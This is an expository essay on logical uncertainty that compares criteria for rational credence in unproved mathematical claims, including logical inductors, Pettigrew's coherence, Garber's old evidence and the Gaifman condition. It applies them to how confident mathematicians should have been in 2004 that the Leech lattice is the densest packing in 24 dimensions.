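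Criterion 13, Gaifman inductivity, is the Gaifman condition, which Gaifman proposed in 1964. For Goldbach's conjecture, it requires a reasoner's credence to approach 1 as the range of successfully tested even numbers grows without bound. No method can meet criteria 1, 2 and 13 together. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines which underlying assumptions one might relax.

Criterion 16 is that a reasoner should give sensible answers to counterpossible questions, which ask what would follow from something impossible. In 1993 a mathematician would have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. After the theorem was proved a year later, the strictly logical answer was that anything would follow, including 1 = 2. The first answer is more useful. Cohn and Kumar gave a similar one in 2004 when they showed that any packing denser than the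 Leech lattice could not be a lattice, although no denser packing exists. Several philosophers have written about such questions, and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that they matter for decision-making programs, because a deterministic program that compares its options has to evaluate what would happen if it took an option that it will not take.

### Earlier and shorter lists

In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein published an earlier set of criteria in *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, a survey of the field and its open problems. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the survey, no satisfactory theory yet existed. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a reasoner should treat possibilities that she does not know are logically impossible, and what prior credences she should give them. Their criteria describe an ideal prior that a program might approximate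 more and more closely, and Soares regarded them as a test of whether an idea was worth pursuing.

One objection at the time was that criteria should apply to the whole procedure for assigning credences, including how it changes them as it computes. The 2016 list goes further in that direction by including efficiency, calibration, self-trust and resistance to practical exploitation, which all matter because the reasoner has limited time. Criterion 4, for example, matters little for an ideal prior, because a coherent reasoner is already certain of the digits of π and doesn't need to rely on the frequency of 7s.

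The slides list only thirteen criteria, leaving out 4, 8, 9 and 16. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists only the first twelve, which are the ones its method satisfies.

Their method produces a logical inductor, a sequence of credences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit without limit. They designed it to meet only criteria 1 and 12, and proved that formal versions of 2 to 11 follow. They take this as evidence that they have captured part of good reasoning, but accept that people may disagree about the criteria it meets only in the limit or with slowly shrinking errors.

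The method meets criteria 1 and 2, so it cannot meet 13. It also fails 14, because it is extremely slow, and 15, because nobody can direct it to think about a particular conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues leave 16 and 17 open. On 16, they expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about what would follow from a false conjecture before it is disproved, but they cannot guarantee this. On 17, a logical inductor does get better at finding patterns in old data, but it does so by trying every efficient method of pattern detection in turn, which does little to explain how a scientist like Einstein finds a theory.

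### What the criteria imply for the Leech lattice

Some of the criteria have no bearing on how confident mathematicians should have been in 2004 that the Leech lattice was the densest packing. Others allow either near-certainty or serious doubt, and four might require near-certainty if read generously.

| Criterion | Bearing on near-certainty in 2004 | Do logical inductors meet it? |
|---|---|---|
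| 1. Computable approximability | none | yes |
| 2. Coherence in the limit | none | yes |
| 3. Approximate coherence | allows it | yes |
| 4. Statistical patterns | might require it | yes |
| 5. Calibration | might require it | yes |
| 6. Non-dogmatism | allows it | yes |
| 7. Uniform non-dogmatism | allows it | yes |
| 8. Universal inductivity | allows it | yes |
| 9. Approximate Bayesianism | allows it | yes |
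| 10. Introspection | none | yes |
| 11. Self-trust | none | yes |
| 12. Approximate inexploitability | allows it | yes |
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | might require it | no |
| 14. Efficiency | none | no |
| 15. Decision rationality | none | no |
| 16. Counterpossible questions | none | unclear |
| 17. Use of old evidence | might require it | unclear |

Non-dogmatism comes closest to forbidding the confidence mathematicians had in 2004, but the reason for the criterion applies only to credences of exactly 0 and 1, so being "nearly sure" is acceptable. If "extreme beliefs" also included a credence of 0.999999, mathematicians would have had to be less sure until 2016. Cohn and Elkies' word "undoubtedly" would violate the criterion only if they meant a credence of exactly 1.

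Resistance to exploitation doesn't help either. Someone who was only 50% sure in 2004 would have lost money by betting that the lattice was not optimal, but no bookie could have guaranteed a win then, because nobody had a proof.

Criterion 4 looks more promising, but it applies when the reasoner knows nothing that bears on the claim, and a proved bound does bear on it. One could read the criterion more loosely and use the size of the gap to define the class of similar claims. Criterion 4 would then require high confidence if the record contained hundreds of settled problems and conjectures with tiny gaps had nearly always turned out true.

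Mathematicians had very few cases to learn from. By 2004 they had settled the packing problem only in dimensions 1 and 2, out of the four dimensions where the linear programming bound seemed to be exact. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a frequency from a small sample, gives a credence of 3/4 after two successes in two trials. That is well short of near-certainty, and the credence would be the same for a gap of 10^-3 as for one of 10^-30 if both belonged to the same class.

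Calibration is easier to satisfy without drawing the inference. Suppose a reasoner gives credence 0.5 to ten conjectures with tiny gaps, all of them true, and to ten unrelated conjectures, all of them false. Half of the twenty are true, so she is calibrated, although she has learned nothing from the gaps. She would be miscalibrated only if she grouped the first ten separately. Garrabrant and colleagues add in their slides that, to avoid exploitation, a reasoner seems to need calibration only on bets that pay out soon enough, and a bet on the Leech lattice would have taken another twelve years to pay out.

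For criterion 13, one can restate the claim about the Leech lattice as the universal statement that, for every whole number n, no packing is denser than the Leech lattice by more than one part in n. Cohn and Kumar's bound confirms this for every n up to about 6·10^29. The criterion is about instances that one can check by routine computation, whereas these need a proof, but the resemblance explains why a reader on LessWrong thought of it. However, the criterion only constrains the limit of the credence as the confirmed range grows forever, so a reasoner could satisfy it and still have been only 1% sure of the claim in 2004.

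Criterion 17 covers a different part of the evidence, the facts already known when a conjecture is made. Mathematicians had known since 1979 that the kissing bound is exact in dimension 24. Under the criterion, that fact should count in favour of the conjecture Cohn and Elkies made in 2003, that a magic function exists in that dimension. The criterion does not specify how much the fact should count, and it does not cover the gap of 2004, which was a new result.

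### The missing demand

Suppose someone has proved that a quantity lies between a and a(1 + g), where a is the candidate value, the exact value people suspect, and g is the gap. For sphere packing in 24 dimensions, a is the density of the Leech lattice. Write c(g) for a reasoner's credence that the quantity is exactly a. The missing criterion can then be put as follows:

*If everything else she knows stays the same, c(g) should rise as g shrinks, and her method should give a reason for how much it rises, even if she has never seen a bound of this kind close completely.*

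The final condition comes from a commenter in *sphere packing and logical uncertainty*, the LessWrong discussion of the Leech lattice. The commenter wanted the size of the remaining region to matter even without positive examples. With plenty of examples, a reasoner could learn the connection from their frequencies under criterion 4.

Criteria 3, 6 and 9 together nearly guarantee the direction of the change. Under non-dogmatism, she starts with some credence in both the candidate value and the larger values. When a better bound rules out some of the larger values, updating by Bayes' theorem redistributes their credence among the values that remain, including a.

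But the criteria leave the amount open. Someone could be convinced that if any packing beats the Leech lattice, it does so by less than one part in 10^40. For her, a gap of 10^-30 is hardly better evidence than a gap of 10^-3, because she already thought the excluded values were very unlikely. Her opinion is strange, but none of the seventeen criteria rules it out.

A rule that tied confidence too rigidly to the gap would also go wrong. The gap for E8 was far wider than the gap for the Leech lattice, largely because Cohn and Kumar had used less computer time on it, and it would be odd to be much less confident about E8 for that reason. A good criterion would have to let confidence level off once the gap is small enough, or account for how much computing went into the bound.

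## Coherence limited to what the reasoner knows, and a Bayesian calculation

The seventeen criteria require confidence to rise as a gap shrinks, but they do not specify by how much. To find out whether anything else does, we need to know what coherence still requires of someone who does not know all of mathematics. Philosophers have worked on that question since 1967, when Ian Hacking published "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability".

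### Worlds that a reasoner has not ruled out

Under the Dutch book argument, a set of bets is irrational if it loses money in every possible world. The usual version counts only logically possible worlds, but Hacking proposed counting all the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out. If she has never calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, she cannot rule out a world in which it is a 3, even if that is logically impossible. A bet that pays off in that world is therefore not foolish given what she knows.

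Hacking also used an undemanding notion of knowledge, under which someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule for combining the two, but not know q because she has never combined them.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, turned Hacking's idea into a fuller theory. One of his examples has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". A person who hasn't looked at the form of C has eight worlds to consider, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. Any credences are then acceptable, even a lower one for C than for A. Once she notices what C says, four worlds remain. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in A and in B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If she later learns that A and B cannot both be true, three worlds remain, and her credence in C must equal that sum.

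In general, her credences must be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds she has not ruled out. Otherwise, a bookie can make a Dutch book that costs her money in all of those worlds, and some other set of credences would be more accurate than hers in every one of them.

Eells objected in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that Hacking's version requires too little. Its bookie may know no more than the bettor does, so he cannot exploit a contradiction in her credences that she has overlooked. She then counts as rational as long as she does not know that she is incoherent.

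Pettigrew answers this using Good's theorem about the value of information. If information takes no effort to get, a person should never expect it to make her decisions worse. She therefore ought to work out a logical consequence whenever the expected benefit to her decisions outweighs the effort of working it out. Someone who doubts that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" is at fault, because checking takes a few seconds, but a first-year student halfway through a long truth table is not. Only beings who can think without effort have to be logically omniscient, which partly provides the allowance for the effort of thinking that Savage had asked for.

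### Learning that a theory implies its evidence

The problem of old evidence gave philosophers another reason to want credences in logical facts. Einstein knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before he had his equations. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber argued that Einstein became more confident in the equations because he discovered that they implied the drift. To model this, Garber needed a reasoner who could give the sentence "h implies e" a credence between 0 and 1, where h is the theory and e is the evidence.

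Garber lowered his ambitions for Bayesian theory. He proposed something like a pocket calculator instead of a scientific robot that thinks in one complete language. The user enters only the sentences that matter for her problem, and the calculator treats "h implies e" as a single unit, ignoring its inner structure. Garber also required that anyone who is sure of both h and "h implies e" be sure of e. He proved that a reasoner can meet this requirement and be coherent over the sentences she has entered while still being unsure of practically every implication.

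In his numerical example, she is certain of e. She gives credence 0.4 to the theory, 0.4 to the implication and 0.3 to both together. When she learns that the implication holds, her credence in the theory rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If she had given the two together a credence of 0.16, the discovery would have left her credence in the theory unchanged, and with 0.1 it would have lowered it to 0.25. The discovery raises her credence in the theory only if she considers the implication more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Garber tried to describe when she should, and reported that he could not do it in any illuminating way.

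Eells examined an attempt by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey assumed, among other things, that a scientist's confidence in her theory would not fall if she learned only that it implies something about the phenomenon, right or wrong. Eells pointed out that this excludes ordinary cases. Suppose she is 60% sure of her theory and thinks it as likely to imply the wrong result as the right one. If she learns that it implies one or the other, her confidence must drop to 50% or less, because a wrong result would refute the theory.

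Even a correct implication can count against a theory. In an example of Jeffrey's, a theory of acupuncture implies the right value for the effect of gravity on the colour of light. A theory of acupuncture with that consequence probably implies everything, which means that it contradicts itself. Eells concluded that no general rule determines when a logical discovery should raise confidence, and that philosophers should study particular historical cases.

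Eells also thought Garber's calculator was too strict in one respect and too lax in another. The user must be certain of every tautology she can build from her units, however long, yet she may doubt "everything that is F is F" if she has entered it as a unit. Eells wanted the requirement of certainty to depend on how complex a logical fact is, but he left others to find a measure of complexity.

### Smaller languages, measured incoherence and patterns

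Gaifman proposed a related restriction in 2004, forty years after his condition on universal statements appeared. His reasoner considers only a limited set of sentences at any moment, and her credences have to respect only deductions whose every step is in that set. Pettigrew prefers not to tie the account to a restricted language, because people can learn a logical truth in many ways.

Hacking enlarged the set of worlds, and Garber and Gaifman shrank the set of sentences. Another strategy is to allow incoherence and measure how severe it is. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who discussed Savage's example of the digit of π in 2012, favour measuring incoherence by the loss a bookie can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. By that standard, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are much more incoherent than credences of 0.501 in each. The measure can be used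 to compare two imperfect reasoners, but not to decide between two who disagree and are equally coherent.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), a paper from agent foundations, proposes a more demanding criterion than coherence in the limit, which permits any credence in a theorem until a proof is found. Inductive coherence requires a program to pick up logical patterns sooner. Suppose that a fast procedure keeps listing triples of sentences, and that exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true. After some point, an inductively coherent program's three credences in each new triple must add up to nearly 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find.

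The program must therefore also learn to give nearly equal credences to provably equivalent sentences, and high credences to sentences that a fast procedure can identify as theorems. All these patterns concern logical relations among sentences, and none concerns the width of a numerical interval.

### The sum but not the split

By 2004, anyone who followed the subject knew that the best packing density in 24 dimensions is at least that of the Leech lattice, because that packing exists, and at most 1 + 1.65·10^-30 times that density. Let E be the statement that the best density equals the Leech lattice's, and G the statement that it is higher but within the upper bound. Exactly one of E and G is true.

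Pettigrew's rule therefore requires her credences in E and G to add up to 1. Credences of 0.999 and 0.001 satisfy it, and so do 0.001 and 0.999. The requirement would be the same if the gap were 27% or 10^-1000. Inductive coherence yields the same sum. It also requires her credence in E to reach 1 eventually, because a proof of E exists, but it doesn't specify when.

Both E and G imply the bound, so learning it and applying Bayes' theorem leaves her odds between them unchanged. That would settle how she should revise her credences if she had already held a credence in G. But few people in 2003 can have had an opinion about the chance that some packing beats the Leech lattice by less than 1.65 parts in 10^30.

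Pettigrew has a rule for learning something on which one had no prior opinion. The reasoner extends her old credences to the new distinctions in any way that agrees with them, and then discards the worlds she has ruled out. Suppose she had credence 0.01 in E and 0.99 in "some packing is denser", with no view about how much denser. If she assigns the whole 0.99 to packings outside the gap, the bound eliminates them and her credence in E rises to 1. If she assigns it all to packings inside the gap, her credence in E stays at 0.01. The rule permits any credence in E from 0.01 to 1, so it forbids only a decrease.

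### The calculation with two priors

To get a number, she needs a prior for how much denser a better packing would be. Let X be the best density divided by the Leech lattice's, so that E says X = 1, and call X − 1 the excess. Give X = 1 a prior probability of 0.01, a deliberately sceptical figure. A positive probability on one exact value of a continuous quantity is a point mass. Write t for the probability that the excess is no larger than the gap, supposing that there is an excess at all. Once she knows the bound, the odds in favour of X = 1 are

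0.01 : 0.99 × t.

Suppose first that she considers all values of the excess between 0 and 1 equally likely. Then t equals the gap, 1.65·10^-30, and the odds come to about 6·10^27 to 1. Her starting credence of 0.01 in X = 1 hardly matters, since it would have had to be around 10^-30 to leave her in real doubt.

Now suppose she has no idea of the scale of the excess, and thinks that it could be tiny. She could express this by giving probability 1/(m + 1) to the excess being at most 2^-m, for every whole number m. The excess is then at most 1/2 with probability 1/2, at most 1/4 with probability 1/3, and so on, with the probability falling very slowly. The gap of 2004 lies between 2^-99 and 2^-98, and rounding it up to 2^-98 makes t equal to 1/99. The odds that the Leech lattice is optimal are then 0.01 to 0.99/99, which is 0.01 to 0.01, so even after the 2004 bound she should give its optimality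 a probability of only 1/2.

The table shows both priors applied to the successive bounds in dimension 24. For the slowly falling prior, each gap is rounded up to a power of 2.

| Bound | Gap | All excesses equally likely | Slowly falling prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best before 2003 | 0.27 | 4% | 2% |
| Cohn and Elkies | 7.1·10^-4 | 93% | 10% |
| Cohn and Kumar | 1.65·10^-30 | 6·10^27 to 1 | 50% |
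| Cohn and Miller, 600 zeros | 7.3·10^-51 | 10^48 to 1 | 63% |

With the slowly falling prior, she would need a gap of about 10^-2950 to become 99% sure. She would also be less confident about E8, at 32%, because its gap was larger, at 10^-14. With the even prior, the odds for E8 are 10^12 to 1, so she is practically certain about both lattices, and extra computer time makes no difference to her.

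If she leaves out the point mass and spreads her credence smoothly over all values of X, her credence in X = 1 starts at 0 and no bound can raise it. She becomes certain that the excess is below 1.65·10^-30 and equally certain that it isn't zero. The same happens with continuous priors in probabilistic numerics, a field that treats the answer to a numerical calculation as an uncertain quantity. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and their co-authors cite a 2015 call by Philipp Hennig, Michael Osborne and Mark Girolami for numerical methods that report uncertainty about their results. A typical method puts a bell curve over the value of an integral and narrows it as the calculation proceeds. The bell curve gives every exact value probability 0, which is harmless for an engineer who needs ten correct digits but not for a mathematician who wants to know whether a bound is exact. It rules out exactness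 before the calculation begins, which violates non-dogmatism.

### Which prior is defensible

Most people would probably favor the even prior, or something near it, because a packing that beat the Leech lattice by a margin of only 10^-30 would seem an absurd coincidence. In 10 dimensions, by comparison, the best known packing beats every known lattice by 8%.

In 24 dimensions, however, a tiny gain in density is easier to achieve than its size suggests. The Leech lattice has one ball per unit of volume, so a cube with sides of 17.4 units holds about 6·10^29 balls. Each ball is 2 units across, so the cube is less than nine balls wide. If somebody could rearrange the balls in every such cube to make room for one more, the density would rise by one part in 6·10^29, which equals the entire gap between the lattice's density and the bound. The bound therefore did not rule out gaining one ball per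 cube in slightly wider cubes. By the same calculation, the bound for E8 ruled out one extra ball per cube for cubes up to about 40 balls wide, so it was the stronger result on this measure even though its gap was 10^16 times as large.

A sceptic could build a prior on this picture by assuming that any improvement would add one ball per cube and that, with probability 1/w, the cube would have to be at least w balls wide. Then t is about 1/9, and her credence in X = 1 after the bound is only about 8%. The one-ball assumption is weak, because a rearrangement of 10^30 balls that gained anything would have to be delicately balanced to gain exactly one, and nobody had found a rearrangement that gained any. Still, the example shows that "all excesses are equally likely" is a substantive belief about packings, since spreading credence evenly over the width of the cube would not spread it evenly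 over the excess.

The usual defence of the point mass is that "X = 1" is simple. The algorithm that Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues adapted from Demski shows how this defence could work. It draws programs at random, with short ones more likely, treats their output as claims about which sentences are true, and keeps the claims that are consistent with those already accepted. A short program can output "X = 1", so the sentence has positive credence from the start.

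Short programs can also output "the excess is 2^-98" or "the excess is 2^-1000", since a larger exponent takes only a few more digits to write. This counts against the even prior. A preference for simplicity therefore supports both the point mass and a slowly falling prior, and the result depends on how much simpler "X = 1" is than the alternatives. If the point mass is 0.5 instead of 0.01, the slowly falling prior gives odds of 99 to 1 after the 2004 bound.

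Simplicity is also an unreliable guide to packing problems. In dimension 16, for example, a simple guess turned out to be wrong. A better reason for the point mass is that a known packing attains the value 1. If no packing is denser than the Leech lattice, X is exactly 1, and this requires no coincidence between unrelated numbers. This reason does not apply when a quantity merely agrees with a familiar constant to thirty decimal places and no known object explains the agreement.

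The choice of prior matters much less to an expert than to a newspaper reader. An expert who was already 99% sure in 2003, because of the kissing numbers and the lattice's other properties, ends up with odds of 9,801 to 1 even with the slowly falling prior. A newspaper reader who knows only the figure of 10^-30 may end up anywhere from 50% sure to nearly certain, depending on her prior, and Bayes' theorem does not determine which prior she should use.

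MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, reaches a similar view in a different way. He models fair bets on unproved statements and applies the model to Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous proofs", arguments that would show a theorem to be very probable but not certain. MacFie comments that such proofs would be inherently subjective. Replacing the subjective element with a record of how similar problems turned out would still require someone to choose the similar problems.

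### What changes when the method counts as evidence

The calculation treated the bound as a fact about X and ignored how it was derived. But a reader of Cohn and Kumar also learns that it came from the linear programming method, which in most dimensions gives bounds well above the best known density. Even if the Leech lattice is optimal, the method could easily have given a bound 5% too high in dimension 24. Do its loose bounds in other dimensions weaken the inference?

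By Garber's condition, the method's success supports X = 1 only to the extent that success was more likely if X = 1 than if not. Let s be the chance that the method gets within the gap when the Leech lattice is optimal, and s′ the chance that it does so when some packing is denser, but by less than the gap. If the excess is larger than the gap, the method cannot succeed, because a valid proof never gives a false bound. Success therefore multiplies the earlier odds by s/s′.

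If the two chances, s and s′, are equal, they cancel, and how rarely the method is exact doesn't matter. The method's four apparent successes in 36 dimensions give a rough value of 1/9 for s. In the worst case for the inference, s′ is 1, which divides the odds by nine. The effect is trivial with the even prior, but with the slowly falling prior and a point mass of 0.01, it lowers her probability from 50% to 10%.

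But an s′ anywhere near 1 is hard to defend. If a packing narrowly beat the Leech lattice, the method would have to give a bound only slightly above that packing's density, and Cohn's tables show no such near misses in the dimensions where the method does not appear to be exact. If s′ is 1/1000, the method's success multiplies the odds by about 111, and the sceptic who was 50% sure is now 99% sure.

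## Gaifman's condition: confidence from checked instances

Bayes' theorem does not determine how someone should extrapolate from the packings a bound excludes to those it does not. The Gaifman condition constrains such extrapolation, because it concerns what someone should believe about all cases after checking many.

### The condition and a prior that meets it

In 1982, eighteen years after he proposed the condition, Gaifman and Marc Snir built it into a theory of probability for languages that contain arithmetic. If A(n) is a claim about the whole number n, the condition is:

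P(for every n, A(n)) = the limit of P(A(0) and A(1) and … and A(N)) as N grows.

The credence on the right cannot rise as N grows, because each added instance is one more thing that must be true. It cannot fall below the credence on the left, because the universal statement implies every instance. The condition adds that it must converge to the credence on the left, which leaves no credence for the possibility that A holds for 0, 1, 2 and every later number while the universal statement is false.

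Coherence alone permits that odd possibility, because some structures that satisfy the axioms contain extra "numbers" after all the ordinary ones, and A might fail only for one of these extras. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Marcus Hutter, Kee Siong Ng, John Lloyd and William Uther show that the Gaifman condition amounts to giving such structures no credence. In the remaining structures, any property that fails must fail for something the language can name.

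They also prove exactly when checking instances leads towards certainty. Since the universal statement implies its instances, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(for every n, A(n), given the first N instances) = P(for every n, A(n)) / P(the first N instances).

Suppose she starts with credence 0.01 in the universal statement. Checking the first N instances raises this to only 0.02 if her starting credence that they all hold was 0.5, but to about 0.99 if it was 0.0101. Her new credence is her starting credence in the universal statement divided by her starting credence in the N instances. If the first is above 0, this ratio approaches 1 as N grows, because the Gaifman condition requires the second to fall toward the first.

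To show that such credences exist, Hutter and his colleagues construct some. They list every sentence that is true in at least one structure of the permitted kind and choose one such structure for each sentence. The i-th structure gets a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), and the weights add up to 1. The credence in any sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true. Every sentence on the list therefore starts with a credence above 0, and the Gaifman condition holds because the forbidden structures have no weight. However, no program can write out the list.

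Abram Demski's 2012 prior gives up the condition to gain computability. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the original construction as drawing single sentences at random instead of programs, each with a positive probability, and keeping the consistent ones. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it is ever kept. No program can recognise every inconsistency, but a program can search for longer and longer proofs of inconsistency and correct its credences as it finds them. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Demski's approximation at stage n gives credence 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less.

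Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms cannot prove it. The sentence "some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes" is false, but it contradicts nothing the axioms can prove. The process might draw this sentence first and keep it for good. No number of successful checks reduces the chance of that, so the credence in Goldbach's conjecture never gets close to 1. Logical inductors fail the condition for a similar reason, since they can forever keep some credence that a computation will stop when it never does.

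Hutter and his colleagues point out that no prior can meet both the Gaifman condition and strict non-dogmatism, which requires positive credence in every sentence that is free of contradiction. One example is the consistency of arithmetic, the universal statement that no proof from the axioms ends in a contradiction. Anyone can confirm this for a particular proof by reading the last line. If the axioms are consistent, a reasoner who knows every theorem is certain of each instance, so the Gaifman condition makes her certain of the whole statement. But Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove it, so strict non-dogmatism would require her to keep some doubt.

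### The Leech lattice as a universal statement

The claim that the Leech lattice is optimal is equivalent to a universal statement about margins of one part in n. Powers of 2 serve equally well and give fewer instances to count:

*For every whole number k, no packing is denser than the Leech lattice by a factor of more than 1 + 2^-k.*

A packing that beat the lattice by any margin would violate this for every sufficiently large k. The gap in the 2004 bound is between 2^-99 and 2^-98, so the bound confirms the instances up to k = 98.

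In principle, a computation can settle almost any instance. Let N(s) be the largest number of points that fit in a 24-dimensional cube s units wide with every two at least 2 units apart. The points can serve as the centres of balls of radius 1. Repeating the filled cube throughout space, with gaps of 2 units between copies, gives a packing with N(s) balls per (s + 2)^24 units of volume. No packing can have more than N(s) balls per s^24 units of volume, because some cube of that size would then contain more than N(s) centres. As s grows, these lower and upper bounds converge to the best possible density.

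A program can find N(s) because of a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture*, a paper on a packing problem in three dimensions, explains that the elementary theory of the real numbers is decidable, so a program can work out whether any statement in its language is true. "At least m such points fit in the cube" is such a statement. The method is hopeless in practice, since the cube would have to be about 10^31 units wide to settle k = 98. Cohn and Kumar's linear programming bound settled that case with a month of computing.

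The exception would arise if the best packing were denser than the Leech lattice by a factor of exactly 1 + 2^-k for some k. The two estimates would then converge on that threshold without ever showing which side of it the best density lies on. This could happen for at most one k, and for none if the Leech lattice is optimal.

Manin and Marcolli (2022), in *Computability questions in the sphere packing problem*, write that nobody knows whether the packing problem is decidable in any dimension where it remains unsolved. This is compatible with the argument above, because a program that can calculate a number to any accuracy may still be unable to determine whether that number exactly equals a given value. They note that an argument due to Voronoi settles the exact question for lattice packings, because only finitely many lattices are local optima and an algorithm can list them all.

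One can also restate the claim as a comparison of whole numbers, which a program can make exactly, so that no borderline case arises. The Leech lattice has exactly one ball per unit of volume, so it is optimal if and only if, for every whole number s, no packing that repeats in cubes s units wide has more than s^24 balls in each cube. This covers all packings because repeating packings come within any chosen margin of the greatest density, as Cohn and Elkies prove in an appendix.

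The table shows how many instances each bound in dimension 24 confirms when the claim is stated in terms of one part in n, 2^-k, or cubes s units wide.

| Bound | Gap | n up to | k up to | s up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best before 2003 | 0.27 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cohn and Elkies | 7.1·10^-4 | 1,414 | 10 | 1 |
| Cohn and Kumar | 1.65·10^-30 | 6·10^29 | 98 | 17 |
| Cohn and Miller, 600 zeros | 7.3·10^-51 | 1.4·10^50 | 166 | 122 |

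The bound of 2004 confirms 6·10^29, 98 or 17 instances, depending on what counts as an instance. The number of successful checks therefore doesn't measure the strength of the evidence.

### A limit without a rate

Hutter's idealised reasoner is logically omniscient, so she doesn't represent a mathematician in 2004. To apply the condition to a real person, we have to treat each instance as a separate fact she learns, much as Garber's calculator treated "h implies e" as a single unit. The formula for the effect of checking instances then applies unchanged, and her credence must approach 1 as k grows.

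But her credence may approach 1 as late as she likes. Suppose she gives credence 0.01 to the lattice being optimal and 0.99 to some packing beating it by a margin between 2^-200 and 2^-99. The first 98 instances don't change her credence, so she is still 1% sure after the 2004 bound. By k = 200 she is certain, so she meets the condition. She would also have met it if she had started with any other nonzero credence, such as 0.5 or 0.999, and she would still have had that credence at k = 98.

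The Gaifman condition adds no requirement in the limit for the Leech lattice statement, because the statement has a proof and coherence in the limit already requires credence 1 in anything proved. The condition requires more than coherence only for universal statements that are true but have no proof.

Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, argues that if every new instance adds some support and the total can never exceed 1, then almost all the support that instances can ever give comes from some finite initial stretch of them. For the Leech lattice, this means that confidence has to level off at some k, as a sensible rule for near-tight bounds should allow. The argument doesn't determine that k, which could be 10 or 1,000,000.

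Being sure of the next instance is also different from being sure of all of them. With the slowly falling prior and a point mass of 0.01, a reasoner who has just learned the 2004 bound is 99.5% sure that the instance k = 99 holds, but only 50% sure that every instance does.

### What the condition costs

Goldbach's conjecture and the claim about the Leech lattice each put a single "for every" in front of something a computation can check. The twin prime conjecture is one logical level higher, in the form logicians call Π2. It states that for every n there is a pair of primes 2 apart, both larger than n. A search can confirm an instance by finding such a pair, but if there is none, the search never ends.

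At a workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved that meeting the Gaifman condition for universal statements leads to failures at this next level. Any program that assigns credences, satisfies some plausible coherence requirements and becomes ever more confident of each true universal statement will give arbitrarily low limiting credences to some short, true Π2 statements. MIRI released their report in December 2014.

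A sentence about the program's own credences shows how this can happen. Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences yields a sentence S that amounts to "for every stage of the computation, there is a later stage at which the credence in S is below 0.001". Suppose that S is false:

1. After some stage m, the credence in S never drops below 0.001.
2. "At every stage after m, the credence in S is at least 0.001" is then a true universal statement, since one can check each stage by running the program. The program's credence in it must approach 1.
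3. This statement implies that S is false, so the credence in S must approach 0, which contradicts step 1.

S is therefore true, but the credence in it repeatedly drops below 0.001, so it can only settle at 0.001 or lower, if it settles at all. Each instance of S is easy to confirm by running the program until the next drop. If the Gaifman condition applied to S as well, the credence in S would therefore have to approach 1. So a program that satisfies the condition for universal statements must violate it for statements one level more complex, such as S.

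S is an artificial sentence, and the theorem gives no reason to think the program would disbelieve the twin prime conjecture. It also doesn't count against a high credence in the optimality of the Leech lattice, which is a universal statement.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Antoine Mercier, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Elijah Spiegel show that a coherent reasoner who obeys the condition at every level has credence 1 in every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 in every false one. If a statement of the form "there is an n such that A(n)" is true, where A(n) is checkable, she is certain of it because a calculation that finds n proves it. If the statement is false, she gives credence 0 to every instance, and the condition then forces credence 0 in the whole statement. Since her credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, she is also right about every statement of the form "for all n,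 A(n)". The same argument then applies at each higher level.

Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic, so no formula can define her credences either. Her credences are much worse than uncomputable, because they can't be defined even by a formula that describes an infinite search through the numbers, where each step requires another infinite search, and so on to any finite depth.

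Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem and proposed calling a probability definable if a formula defines its values for simple sentences about empirical matters. Mercier and his co-authors object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language. Their definition would also not help with sphere packing.

Their alternative drops the Gaifman condition and requires only that the credences be coherent and give every theorem credence 1. A program can then approach suitable credences in the limit, but no one can tell at any finite stage how close it is, or even whether its current figure is too high or too low. They consider this unsatisfactory. Scientists trust statistical methods with long-run guarantees only when they know that the errors shrink at a reasonable rate. The Gaifman condition has the same weakness when used to judge what anyone should have believed in 2004.

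### Are checked instances a biased sample?

Some people think that checked instances are poor evidence in mathematics, and a rate of convergence would not satisfy them. The logician Gottlob Frege held this view in 1884. He argued that any place in space is as good as any other for testing a physical law, but that a number's position in the series affects its properties. Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, turned this into an argument about sampling. People can only check comparatively small numbers out of infinitely many, and size is known to affect a number's properties, so their samples are always biased. Baker concluded that successful checks should not raise anyone's confidence in a universal statement at all.

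Two historical cases offer some support. In 1919 George Pólya counted the prime factors of each number up to 1,500, with repetitions, so that 12 = 2·2·3 has three. At every point in the list, at least half of the numbers so far had an odd number of factors. He conjectured that this continues forever, but in 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that it does not. In the second case, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x gives too high a figure for every x that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved that it is too low for some larger x. Paseau reports that this first happens at or before about 1.4·10^316.

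The philosophers Sean Walsh and Daniel Waxman replied that scientific samples are biased too, since scientists can only observe things near them in space and time. Baker answered that nearness is relative to the observer, whereas being small is an objective property that is known to affect how numbers behave.

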